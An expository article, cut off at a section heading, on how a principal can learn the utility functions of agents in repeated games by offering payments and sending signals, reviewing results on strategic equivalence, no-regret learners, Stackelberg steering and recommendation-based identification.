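# Learning agents' utility functions by paying them and sending them signals

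## The principal, the agents and the learning problem

Game theory usually predicts what several agents will do from their preferences and the rules under which they interact. Inverse game theory infers the agents' preferences from their observed actions. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied this inverse problem for an observer who can only watch. In a handful of recent papers, the observer can also promise agents money for particular actions and send them private messages before they act. Such an observer is called a principal, or sometimes a mediator.

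Watching what agents choose reveals at most how they rank their options. A commuter who takes the train every day evidently prefers it to the bus and the car, but the daily trips don't show by how much, or whether the commuter prefers the bus to the car. Suppose an employer now offers money for taking the bus. If the commuter stays on the train at 2 euros a day and switches at 3, the train was worth between 2 and 3 euros a day more than the bus. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, asked whether a principal can use such payments to learn the utility functions of all the agents in a game. They proved that it can, to any desired precision, except for a part of utility that doesn't affect an agent's choices.

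### The game

In a normal-form game, each of n agents picks one action without seeing what the others pick. An action profile lists one action for each agent. Agent i's utility function, U_i, assigns every action profile a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same game every round, and their utilities stay fixed.

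Two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, and each can wait or go. Each cell gives the first driver's utility, followed by the second driver's.

| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| First driver goes | 0.7, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

Here the number of agents (n) is 2, the largest number of actions any agent has (m) is 2, and the number of action profiles (M) is 4. The table holds eight utilities, and the principal initially knows none of them. With ten agents instead of two, each still with two actions, there would be 1,024 action profiles and 10,240 utilities.

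An agent may also randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and its utility is the average over the outcomes it produces. If the second driver goes with probability 1/3, the first driver expects a utility of about 0.467 from either waiting or going, so any mixture of the two is equally good. When both drivers go with probability 1/3, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The bridge game has two other Nash equilibria, in which one driver goes for certain and the other waits.

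### One round of play

Each round of the repeated game has four steps.

1. The principal sets a payment function for each agent, which promises a non-negative amount for each of that agent's actions.
2. The principal sends each agent a private signal.
3. The agents choose their actions simultaneously.
4. The principal observes the action profile, and each agent receives its utility plus the payment promised for the action it took.

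Agent i's reward is therefore U_i(a) + P_i(a_i), where a is the action profile, a_i is the agent's own action in it and P_i is the payment function. If the principal promises the first driver 0.3 for waiting, that driver's utilities in the top row rise from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.5, and the rest of the table stays the same. The principal can change both payments and signals between rounds based on the agents' past actions. It sees their actions but never their rewards. At the start, it knows only which actions each agent has and that utilities lie between 0 and 1.

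Two actions can differ in utility by at most 1, so promising to pay 2 for one action makes it better for the agent than any other by at least 1, whatever the agent wants. The learning methods of Zhang and colleagues never need to promise an agent more than 2 in a round. The model assumes that money adds to utility one for one, so it does not fit an agent who values an extra euro less when already doing well.

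A smaller example makes it easier to see how payments work. One agent chooses among three actions, A, B and C, which are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the agent. The principal does not know these values. It can at best learn the differences between them, which are 0.3 between A and B and 0.4 between B and C. It cannot learn their absolute level, because adding the same amount to all three would not change any of the agent's choices.

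### How agents choose

An agent's action is evidence about its utility only under some assumption about how agents choose. The assumptions used in the literature vary widely in how much they require of an agent.

The simplest model of agent behavior is best response, in which the agent takes the action with the highest utility, including payments, given what it expects the others to do. Without payments, the three-action agent plays A. If the principal promises 0.2 for B, B's utility rises to 0.8 and the agent still plays A. If the principal promises 0.4, B's utility rises to 1.0 and the agent immediately switches to B.

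With several agents, each agent's best response depends on what it expects the others to do, which the principal cannot see. Rationalizable play avoids this problem. An action is dominated if another action, or a mixed strategy, is better whatever the others do. The rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly deleting dominated actions until none remain. In the unpaid bridge game, neither action is dominated, because waiting is better if the other driver goes and going is better if the other driver waits. All four outcomes therefore remain possible. Suppose the principal now promises the first driver 0.3 for waiting. Waiting then earns the first driver 0.9 rather than 0.7 if the second driver waits, and 0.5 rather than 0 if the second driver goes, so going is dominated. The second driver can work out that the first will wait, and therefore goes, so paying one driver determines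 what both do. With a single agent, rationalizable play is the same as best response because there are no other agents to reason about.

Real choices are noisier than that. Under quantal response, an agent takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. In the common logit form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λU), where U is its utility including payments and λ measures how strongly the agent favours actions with higher utility. With λ = 5, the unpaid three-action agent plays A about 80 per cent of the time, B about 18 per cent and C about 2 per cent. At λ = 0 it picks at random. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to several agents who respond noisily and expect each other to do so. They showed that in the logit form such play approaches Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes, and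 they fitted the model to data from various experiments.

All three assumptions have the agent respond to the payments in force now. An agent that learns from experience may lag behind them, and for such agents the standard assumption concerns regret. Regret is the amount by which the best single action, played in every round, would have beaten what the agent earned, with the other agents' actions and the payments held as they were. In symbols, agent i's regret after T rounds is

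R(T) = max over actions b of Σ_t [reward for b in round t − reward actually received in round t].

Suppose the three-action agent plays five rounds and the principal promises 0.5 for B from the second round on.

| Round | A would earn | B would earn | C would earn | Agent plays | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | C | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | A | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | A | 0.9 |
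| 4 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | B | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 | B | 1.1 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | | 4.2 |

The best single action in hindsight is B, which would have earned 5.0. The agent earned 4.2, so its regret is 0.8, or 0.16 per round. Regret can also be negative. An agent that played A in the first round and B in the other four would have earned 5.3, more than any fixed action, so its regret would have been −0.3.

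A no-regret agent is one whose average regret goes to zero over time. The theorems also need a rate, usually that total regret over T rounds never exceeds C√T for some constant C. With C = 1, that allows an average regret of 0.1 a round over 100 rounds and 0.01 over 10,000. An agent can meet such a bound without predicting future rounds. The most common method in games, multiplicative weights, gives each action a probability that rises exponentially with what the action would have earned so far. Its total regret grows in proportion to √(T log m), where m is the number of actions. The assumption does not require this or any other method, and an agent can behave arbitrarily in any particular round as long as its regret stays within the bound.

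### What a signal does

In a mixed strategy, each agent uses its own random device to choose an action, independently of the others. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies*, studied what becomes possible when the devices are linked. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, go through one of his examples. The bridge game is that example with one of each player's three actions removed and the payoffs divided by ten.

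Suppose a mediator draws one of three action profiles with equal probability: both drivers wait, only the first goes, or only the second goes. The mediator tells each driver only their own action. A driver told to go knows that the other will wait, so going earns 0.7 and waiting earns 0.6. A driver told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so waiting earns 0.4 on average and going earns 0.35. Neither driver gains by disobeying if the other obeys, so the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. Each driver earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0.467 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 0.45 if they took turns.

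In general, a probability distribution p over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent i, every action a_i the mediator might recommend and every alternative b_i,

Σ p(a_i, a_−i) [U_i(a_i, a_−i) − U_i(b_i, a_−i)] ≥ 0,

where a_−i stands for the actions of everyone else and the sum runs over all of these. Aumann's own devices could reveal any kind of private information, not only advice. But whatever outcome a more elaborate device can produce, a mediator can reproduce by recommending actions, so nothing is lost by thinking of signals as recommendations. Advice has limits, of course. If the mediator always told both drivers to wait, each would see the chance to go and earn 0.7. A principal with money could stop this by promising slightly more than 0.1 for waiting.

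When the agents are learners, the principal can also use signals to teach them different behavior in different rounds. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) let the principal attach a context to each round. An agent keeps a separate learning record for each context and updates it only in rounds with that context. If the principal pays for B in "red" rounds and pays nothing in "green" ones, the three-action agent can learn to play B on red and A on green, and when red returns after a long absence, the agent resumes from its existing red record. Zhang and colleagues build the same idea into their assumption about regret, which requires the bound to hold for each signal separately and throughout the interaction, not only at the end. An agent can satisfy this by running one independent learning algorithm per signal. The principal cannot enforce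 this assumption, which is natural for software but rather strong for a person, who may well remember last week's red bonus while looking at a green signal.

### From watching to paying

The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he introduced revealed preference in a 1938 article because he wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a price change had left the consumer better off. A shopper who buys one basket when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first.

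Such comparisons can conflict. Suppose a shopper buys four apples and one loaf when apples cost 2 and loaves 1, and the next day buys one apple and four loaves when the prices are reversed. Each day the shopper spent 9 and passed over the other day's basket, which cost 6. No utility function that rises with the amount of each good can fit both purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases contains no cycles of this kind, some continuous and increasing utility function accounts for all of them. Requiring the function to be increasing rules out a constant one, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* would fit any data, since a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything.

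It is easier to find a utility function that fits past purchases than one that predicts future ones. Beigman and Vohra (2006) showed that the class of all increasing utility functions is so flexible that no finite number of purchases allows useful prediction, even with unlimited computing power, unless the observer knows more about the utility function or future prices. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) therefore restricts the class. In its simplest case, every unit of a good is worth the same to the shopper. If the shopper buys more of good i than of good j, the ratio of i's value to j's must be at least the ratio of their prices, and each day's purchases tighten the bounds on these ratios. The number of purchases this method needs grows roughly with the square of the number of goods. Prices come from a fixed random distribution, so the observer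 cannot choose the most informative ones.

Inverse game theory extends the problem to several agents. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, start from an observed correlated equilibrium and look for utilities consistent with it. The condition for correlated equilibrium is linear in the utilities, so a linear program can find them, and for many standard families of games it does so quickly even with many players. Utilities of zero everywhere always satisfy the condition. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude this solution by requiring the unknown parameters to sum to one, which still leaves a region of candidates.

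Later work has mostly changed what counts as equilibrium behaviour. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study games in which a leader moves first and a follower answers by quantal response, and find that the follower's noise makes its utility easier to learn. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) still fits utilities to an equilibrium, while *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) allows play that is only approximately in equilibrium.

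Zhang and colleagues raise two objections to this tradition. The first is that a fixed set of data often contains too little information. If the unpaid three-action agent best-responds for a thousand rounds, the observer sees it choose A every time. Those choices are consistent with utilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, but equally with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and no estimator can distinguish the two from this data. The objection seems decisive in this case, and it is the clearest reason for letting the observer intervene.

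The other objection is that agents may not be in equilibrium. Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, so it is odd to assume that agents routinely do it. This objection is weaker against Kuleshov and Schrijvers, because correlated equilibria are easy to compute and the average play of no-regret agents tends towards them or a looser version of them. But this is true only of long-run averages, and Yorulmaz and Başar note that agents who adapt with limited information under changing conditions may not come near any equilibrium in the time an observer has. The work on paying agents therefore mostly assumes rationalizable play or bounded regret instead of equilibrium. These assumptions are weaker, since agents in a Nash equilibrium play only rationalizable actions and have no regret on average. A method that works under either assumption therefore also works for agents in a Nash equilibrium.

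## What observed behaviour can and cannot reveal about utility

An agent chooses by comparing its own actions, so its choices reveal only the differences in utility between those actions. The principal cannot learn the rest of the utility function, however long it watches or however much it pays. For a single agent, the hidden part is just one number, the overall level of utility, but with several agents it is much larger because it includes how much each agent gains or loses from what the others do.

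### The part of utility that cancels out

Let W_i be any function that attaches a number to each combination of the other agents' actions, and suppose agent i's utility were U_i(a) + W_i(a_−i) instead of U_i(a). With payments included, the advantage of action a_i over action b_i would be

[U_i(a_i, a_−i) + W_i(a_−i) + P_i(a_i)] − [U_i(b_i, a_−i) + W_i(a_−i) + P_i(b_i)],

and the two W_i terms cancel. An agent usually has to choose before it knows what the others will do, but this doesn't help the principal. Whatever probabilities the agent attaches to the others' actions, the average of W_i is the same for each of its own actions and cancels again.

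All the models of choice introduced so far depend on utility only through such differences. Adding W_i changes neither the action a best-responding agent picks nor which actions are dominated. In logit quantal response, W_i multiplies the weight of every action by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised. Regret compares the reward for a fixed action b with the reward the agent received, and W_i cancels because both rewards contain it.

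Zhang and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if each agent i's utilities in them differ only by a term W_i that does not depend on agent i's own action. This term is the only part of an agent's utility function that behaviour cannot reveal. If two utility functions give the same difference between every pair of agent i's actions, then subtracting one function from the other leaves a term that does not depend on agent i's action, which is a W_i.

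In the bridge game, a driver who goes instead of waiting gains 0.1 in utility if the other driver waits and loses 0.2 if the other driver goes. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from each driver's utility whenever the other driver waits and add 0.5 whenever the other driver goes.

| | Second driver waits | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| First driver waits | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| First driver goes | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

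The gaps are still +0.1 and −0.2, so the game has the same three Nash equilibria and each driver responds to payments exactly as before. But in the original game the drivers' total utility is highest when both wait (1.2) and lowest when both go (0). In the altered game it is highest when both go (1.0) and lowest when both wait (0.2). A principal who wanted to help the drivers could not tell from their behaviour which outcome to bring about.

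Agent i has M utilities, one for each action profile, and the hidden part, W_i, can take a separate value for each combination of the others' actions. If every agent has two actions, there are M/2 such combinations, so a principal can learn at most M/2 utility differences for each agent. In the ten-agent game, which has 10,240 utilities, a principal can learn at most 5,120 differences in total.

This argument assumes that an agent takes the others' actions as given when it chooses, but patient drivers who meet every day may not. In the original game they could agree to wait every time, earning 0.6 each, and fall back on the mixed equilibrium, worth 0.467 each, if either broke the agreement. In the altered game waiting together earns only 0.1 each and the mixed equilibrium 0.3, so they would do better to agree to go every time, which earns 0.5 each. Agents who try to influence each other's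 later actions can thus behave differently in strategically equivalent games, although such agents may also have reasons to mislead the principal. Applying the cancellation also takes more care in games with several moves, where a choice depends on what the agent expects from the rest of the game (its continuation value).

### What counts as learning a game

Since no principal can recover U_i itself, Zhang and colleagues define success up to strategic equivalence. A principal ε-learns a game if it outputs a function Ũ_i for each agent i such that, for some functions W_i,

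|U_i(a) + W_i(a_−i) − Ũ_i(a)| ≤ ε for every agent i and every action profile a.

W_i has to exist, but the principal does not need to know it. For the agent whose three actions are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, an output of 0.72, 0.40 and 0 is accurate to within 0.01, because lowering the true utilities by 0.19 gives 0.71, 0.41 and 0.01, each within 0.01 of the output. The estimated gaps between successive actions are 0.32 and 0.40, while the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.4. In general, if an output is accurate to within ε, the estimated gap between any two of an agent's actions is within 2ε of the true gap.

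Learning a game up to strategic equivalence is enough to predict and influence behaviour. Strategically equivalent games have the same Nash and correlated equilibria, both exact and approximate. In an approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than some small amount by deviating. If a principal ε-learns a game and computes an exact equilibrium of its estimate, no agent in the true game can gain more than 2ε by deviating from it. The principal also knows how much it would have to pay to influence behaviour. In either version of the bridge game, it must pay each driver slightly more than 0.1 to keep both waiting.

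The principal cannot work out the agents' welfare. It doesn't know whether one agent is better off than another, whether an agent prefers one equilibrium to another, or how much an agent's action harms its neighbours. The last of these matters to a principal who wants to set a toll equal to the harm each driver causes, because that harm is entirely in the other drivers' W terms. Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 narrows the possible utility levels a little. For example, the three-action agent's best action is worth 0.7 more than its worst, so it must be worth at least 0.7. An option to stay at home would help more if it were worth the same to a driver whatever the others did. It would then be another action in the table, and the principal could measure every outcome on the bridge against it.

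### Watching an equilibrium

A principal that only watches usually learns much less than the differences. Suppose it observes the two drivers in their mixed equilibrium for so long that it knows exactly how often each goes, namely one time in three. The first driver must then be indifferent, so

2/3 × (gap if the other waits) + 1/3 × (gap if the other goes) = 0,

where each gap is the utility of going minus that of waiting. The true gaps of +0.1 and −0.2 satisfy this equation. So do −0.1 and +0.2, which describe a driver who wants to do the same as the other, and so do two gaps of zero, because constant utilities fit any equilibrium.

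One response is to report all the games that fit the observed behaviour. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, study two players who repeatedly draw their actions from a fixed Nash equilibrium. The observer sees only the actions and estimates the feasible payoff set, which contains every pair of payoff tables for which the players' strategies are an equilibrium. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every game in the true set is within ε, in every payoff, of some game in the estimated set, and vice versa. They use the obvious estimator, which takes the observed action frequencies as the players' strategies and returns every game in which those frequencies are an equilibrium.

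If agents play an exact equilibrium, any fixed number of observations can be too few to estimate the feasible set, which is the set of utility functions consistent with their behaviour. Suppose a commuter takes the train on all thousand trips we observe. If the commuter never takes the bus, the train is at least as good as the bus. If the commuter takes the bus once in a million trips, the two must be equally good, because in an exact equilibrium an agent randomizes only between actions of equal value. A thousand trips will almost certainly look the same in both cases, even though the feasible sets are very different. The number of observations needed to tell the cases apart grows without limit as bus trips become rarer.

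Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming either that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability π_min, or that the players are in an α-Nash equilibrium, in which a player can gain at most α by deviating. With m actions per player and a permitted failure probability of δ, the number of observations needed is as follows, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

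| How the players behave | Observations needed |
|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium, no minimum probability | No finite number is enough in the worst case |
| Exact equilibrium, minimum probability π_min | log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (m + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| α-Nash equilibrium, small ε | (m + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α) |

The formula for exact equilibria has one term for identifying which actions the players use and another for estimating how often they use them. With ten actions each, ε = 0.1, and δ and π_min both 0.05, it comes to about 1,360. For approximate equilibria with α = 0.01, the corresponding figure is 130,000. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case, so these rates are due to the problem itself rather than their simple procedure.

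These rates concern only how precisely the observer knows the boundary of the feasible set. More observations do not shrink the set itself, which always contains the constant game. To rule that game out, the observer needs outside knowledge or some way of changing the agents' situation.

### A leader that can only change its own strategy

An observer who also plays in the game can learn about another player's utility by varying its own strategy and watching the response. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a mixed strategy and a follower responds to it. Suppose the second driver is the leader and goes with probability q. The first driver's expected gain from going is 0.1 − 0.3q, so a best-responding driver stops going once q exceeds 1/3. By trying different values of q, the leader learns that the first driver gains from going when the leader waits, and loses twice as much from going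 when the leader goes. This rules out the constant game and the driver who wants to match the other.

The leader still cannot learn the scale of the driver's payoffs, because a driver with gaps of +0.2 and −0.4 would switch at the same q. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, therefore treat two payoff tables for the follower as equivalent if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that depends only on the leader's action. They prove that if a follower's play has low regret under one table, it has low regret under every equivalent table, up to a constant factor.

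Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar's main result concerns a leader facing a follower who learns instead of best-responding. The leader wants to earn its Stackelberg value, the most it could get by committing to one strategy against a follower who best-responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Earlier work showed that a leader who knows the follower's payoffs can, under mild conditions, get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner. They show that a leader who does not know the payoffs can fail, even if it has narrowed them down to two possibilities. The table gives their example with one small constant set to 0.1. Each cell lists the payoff if the follower plays left, then the payoff if it plays right.

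| Leader plays | Leader earns | Follower earns, candidate 1 | Follower earns, candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 or 0 | 0 or 0.1 | 1 or 0 |
| Down | 1 or 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Candidate 1 always prefers right, so the leader's best option is to play down and earn 0.1. Candidate 2 prefers left whenever the leader plays up more than half the time, so the leader can earn almost 0.5 against candidate 2 by playing up slightly more often than down.

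Suppose the follower always plays right. A leader that does well against candidate 1 has to play down in nearly every round, and as long as it does, right is also the best action for candidate 2. The follower therefore has almost no regret, and the leader never discovers that it could be earning 0.5. Always playing right is not a no-regret method in general, because another leader might play up throughout. The proof therefore has the follower track how much the leader has given up by playing up, and switch to a standard learning method once the total passes a threshold that this particular leader rarely reaches. So for every leader algorithm there is a no-regret follower against which the leader falls short of its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in at least one of the two games. A leader that knew which candidate it faced could steer either of them, so Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar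 attribute the difficulty to learning rather than steering.

The result is narrow because it places few restrictions on the follower. The follower's algorithm can depend on the leader's, and its total regret only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, at no fixed rate. The proof uses this freedom to make the follower's threshold rise with the amount the leader explores. If the leader knew that regret stayed below C√T at all times, it could distinguish these two candidates by playing up for T^(3/4) rounds. The follower would have to play left in most of those rounds under candidate 2 and right under candidate 1, and the leader's loss would be negligible over T rounds. The result also assumes that the leader wants to earn money while learning. A leader that cared only about information could play up for as long as it needed to distinguish the candidates.

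Zhang and colleagues contrast this impossibility with their own theorem that a principal with payments can learn from any no-regret agent. The two results are not quite comparable, because their theorem assumes a C√T bound and does not count the principal's losses from exploring. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) gives a more positive result, showing that a leader can convert any method for finding the Stackelberg strategy from best responses into one that works against a generic no-regret learner. However, the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of best responses the original method needs, which may make the conversion impractical. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar find that knowing how the follower updates its strategy removes the obstacle in some cases. For example, if the follower has two actions and always shifts towards the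 one that would have done better in the last round, the direction of each shift shows which action it prefers, and the leader can find the switching point by binary search.

### Recommendations without payments

A principal can influence what an agent expects the others to do without joining the game or paying anyone. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal that announces a probability distribution over action profiles and recommends actions drawn from it, like the mediator at the bridge. The distribution need not be a correlated equilibrium, so the principal can give an agent any belief about the others' actions. This only works if the agent expects the others to follow their recommendations, even ones they would rather not follow. That is a strong assumption, because the agents are free to disobey and do so whenever the experiment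 is informative.

How much the principal learns depends on how the agents respond. Under best-response feedback, it sees only an action that the agent ranks highest. Alanqary and colleagues compare this with a version of quantal response in which the agent has some chance of taking each action at least as good as the recommended one and never takes a worse one. The logit model instead gives every action some chance. If the principal repeats a recommendation often enough, it can list all the actions that the agent considers at least as good as the recommended one, which a perfect optimizer's choices would not reveal.

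With this kind of noise, Alanqary and colleagues prove that the principal can identify each agent's utilities up to a positive affine transformation,

V_i(a) = λ_i U_i(a) + W_i(a_−i), with λ_i > 0.

The only difference from strategic equivalence is that the scale λ_i is missing. The theorem covers generic games, which excludes coincidences such as three actions whose utilities lie on a straight line. It also requires that no action be weakly dominated. An action is weakly dominated if another action is at least as good in every case and better in some.

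The proof starts from a lemma about the signs of expected gains. For two of an agent's actions, let w list the gains from switching from one to the other, with one entry for each combination of the others' actions. If x lists the probabilities of those combinations, the expected gain is the weighted sum ⟨x, w⟩, and the principal sees only whether it is negative. Suppose that w and another list w′ each contain a positive and a negative entry, and that ⟨x, w⟩ and ⟨x, w′⟩ have the same sign for every x without negative entries. Then, by the lemma, w′ is a positive multiple of w.

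To see why, we first put all the weight on one entry at a time, which gives the sign of each. We then put weight 1 on a positive entry w_j and weight t on a negative entry w_k. The sum w_j + t·w_k changes sign at t = −w_j/w_k, and the corresponding sum for w′ changes sign at the same t only if its two entries have the same ratio. Repeating this for other such pairs fixes all the ratios. For the first driver, w is (0.1, −0.2), so the sign changes at t = 0.5, which corresponds to the other driver going with probability 1/3.

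The lemma leaves each pair of actions with its own scale. But the gain from switching from a to c equals the gain from a to b plus the gain from b to c. In a generic game, these equations hold only if all the pairs share one scale, so a single λ_i remains for each agent. Alanqary and colleagues turn the proof into an algorithm that finds the ratios by binary search.

The argument fails at its first step for dominated actions. If every entry of w is positive, the expected gain is positive under every belief, so the principal never sees it change sign. A single agent has no other agents to form beliefs about, so all its actions except the best are dominated, and recommendations can reveal at most how it ranks them.

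Best-response feedback leaves more about the utility function undetermined even when no action is dominated. Alanqary and colleagues show this with two games in which the player has four actions, a1 to a4, and the opponent has two, b1 and b2. In the first game, a1 to a4 give the player utilities of 0, 3, 5 and 8 against b1, and 8, 6.5, 4.5 and 0 against b2. In the second, they give 0, 2, 6 and 8 against b1, and 8, 7, 3 and 0 against b2. The 0-to-8 scale does not affect the argument. The next table gives the change in the player's utility against b1 and b2 when moving from each action to the next, and the probability of b1 above which the move raises expected utility.

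| Move | Gains in the first game | Gains in the second game | Pays once b1 has probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a2 | +3, −1.5 | +2, −1 | 1/3 |
| a2 to a3 | +2, −2 | +4, −4 | 1/2 |
| a3 to a4 | +3, −4.5 | +2, −3 | 3/5 |

Both games have the same switching points, so a best-responding player behaves identically in them under every belief. Yet rescaling the first game by a single factor cannot produce the second, which shrinks the first and last moves by a third and doubles the middle one. The noisy player's behaviour would reveal the difference. If the principal recommends a1 and sets the probability of b1 at 0.43, a2 is the best response in both games. But a3 is better than a1 in the first game and worse in the second, so the noisy player sometimes takes a3 in the first game and never in the second.

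The general description of what best responses leave open is geometric. Plot each action as a point whose coordinates are its utilities against b1 and b2, and join the outermost points into a polygon. A belief is then a direction, and the best response to it is the corner that lies furthest in that direction. The directions that favour a given corner form its normal cone, and all the cones together make up the polygon's normal fan. For the two games above, the part of the fan that corresponds to possible beliefs looks like this:

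```
Probability of b1
0                  1/3       1/2   3/5                      1
|-------------------|---------|-----|-----------------------|
         a1             a2      a3             a4
```

Alanqary and colleagues prove that two generic games without weakly dominated actions are indistinguishable under best-response feedback exactly when every agent's fan is the same in both games over all possible beliefs. In the example, stretching or shrinking any of the three edges between neighbouring corners without turning it leaves the fan unchanged. Best responses therefore leave three separate scales unknown to the principal, whereas noisy feedback would leave only one. When the opponents have more than two combinations of actions, three regions of the fan can meet at a single belief. The scales of those three actions are then tied together because gains must add up, so best responses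 may reveal more in larger games than in this example.

### What payments add

Payments let the principal measure an agent's utilities in units of money. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change its best responses when it is unpaid, but can change them when it is paid. The three-action agent switches from A to B when the payment for B exceeds 0.3, while an agent with utilities of 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1 ranks the actions in the same order but switches at 0.15. Payments therefore reveal the scale λ_i, which recommendations leave undetermined, and only the W_i term remains hidden.

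Payments also reveal utility comparisons that beliefs alone cannot. A dominated action stops being dominated when the principal pays enough for it, so payments reveal the utility gaps even of a single agent with no opponent to form beliefs about. They also distinguish the two four-action games. A player who is sure that the opponent will play b2 needs a payment of 1.5 to switch from a1 to a2 in the first game, but only 1 in the second.

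Payments make it possible to separate a noisy agent's preferences from its noise. In the logit model, an unpaid agent's choice frequencies depend only on the differences in utility between its actions multiplied by λ, which measures how strongly it favours better actions. An agent with λ = 5 and utility differences of 0.3 and 0.4 therefore chooses exactly like one with λ = 10 and differences of 0.15 and 0.2. The two can be distinguished by paying each 0.1 for choosing B, which raises the log odds of B against A by 0.5 for the first agent and by 1 for the second.

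All this assumes that money adds to utility one for one. Some failures of this assumption do much more damage than others. Suppose an extra euro adds a constant μ_i to agent i's utility instead of 1. The principal then misjudges all of that agent's gaps by the same factor, but its predictions remain correct, because what the agent does depends only on how its gaps compare with the payments. Comparisons between agents, however, become unreliable. If one driver needs 0.1 to give way and another needs 0.3, the second may care three times as much about going first, or may have more money and value each euro less. The principal has learned what each driver would accept, which is useful for setting payments but does not show which driver has more at stake.

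The problem is worse if each additional euro is worth less than the one before. Suppose the three-action agent values the first 0.2 of any payment in full and everything beyond that at half. It switches from A to B at a payment of 0.4, and from A to C at 1.2. A principal that treated these payments as differences in utility would put the gap between A and B at 0.4 and the gap between B and C at 0.8, when they are really 0.3 and 0.4. It would rank the actions correctly but get the relative sizes of the gaps wrong, and so make wrong predictions for any mixture of outcomes. The value of money might also depend on what the other agents do, in which case the principal would be measuring the gaps in one column of the table in a different unit from those in the next. The linear assumption is more plausible when payments are small compared with what an agent already has. However, the theorems that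 follow let payments grow as large as the largest gap in utility, since a smaller payment could not make the agent switch.

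## Agents who respond at once and without error

The easiest agent to learn from is one that best-responds to the current payments without error. Zhang and colleagues analysed such agents in the first version of their paper, from March 2025, but the version published at ICLR 2026 covers only no-regret agents. The earlier analysis is still useful because it shows how fast a principal can learn under ideal conditions. It also contains a lower bound that applies to any kind of agent, as long as the principal sees only actions.

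### Searching for the payment that changes a choice

Suppose the principal promises a payment for action a and nothing for any other action. The smallest payment that makes a best-responding agent take a is

P*(a) = max over actions b of U(b) − U(a),

which is the gap between a and the best action. This gap lies between 0 and 1, so the principal can find it by binary search. It promises the midpoint of the interval that contains the gap, then keeps the lower half if the agent takes a and the upper half if it doesn't.

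For the agent whose actions A, B and C are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the gaps are 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The search for B's gap goes as follows.

| Round | Promised for B | Agent plays | B's gap lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | B | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | B | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.281 | A | 0.281 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.297 | A | 0.297 and 0.3125 |
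| 7 | 0.305 | B | 0.297 and 0.305 |

Seven rounds shrink the interval to a width of 1/128, which is less than 0.01. Seven more put C's gap between 0.695 and 0.703, and another seven put A's between 0 and 0.008. The principal then reports minus the gaps as its estimate of the utility function. If it uses the upper end of each interval, its estimates for A, B and C are −0.008, −0.305 and −0.703. The true utilities minus 0.9 are 0, −0.3 and −0.7, so the estimate is accurate to within 0.01. This takes 21 rounds in total. A principal that began with one unpaid round would see that A is the best action, so it could skip the search for A's gap and finish in 15 rounds.

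In general, the method takes about m log₂(1/ε) rounds to reach precision ε for an agent with m actions. Each further round per action halves the error, so ten rounds per action give a precision of 0.001 and twenty give one in a million. If the promised payment equals the gap, the agent may choose either action, but the search still works because both halves of the interval include the midpoint. Halving the interval reduces the number of rounds, not the total payment, so a principal that wanted to pay as little as possible would search differently.

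However, a single mistake by the agent can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the agent mistakenly stays with A in the first round of the table. The principal concludes that B's gap is at least 0.5 and never tests a lower payment again. The agent takes B in all six remaining rounds, and the search ends with an estimate of about 0.5 instead of 0.3. An agent that learns from experience causes similar trouble without making any mistakes, because it may still be responding to earlier payments.

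### Holding the other agents still

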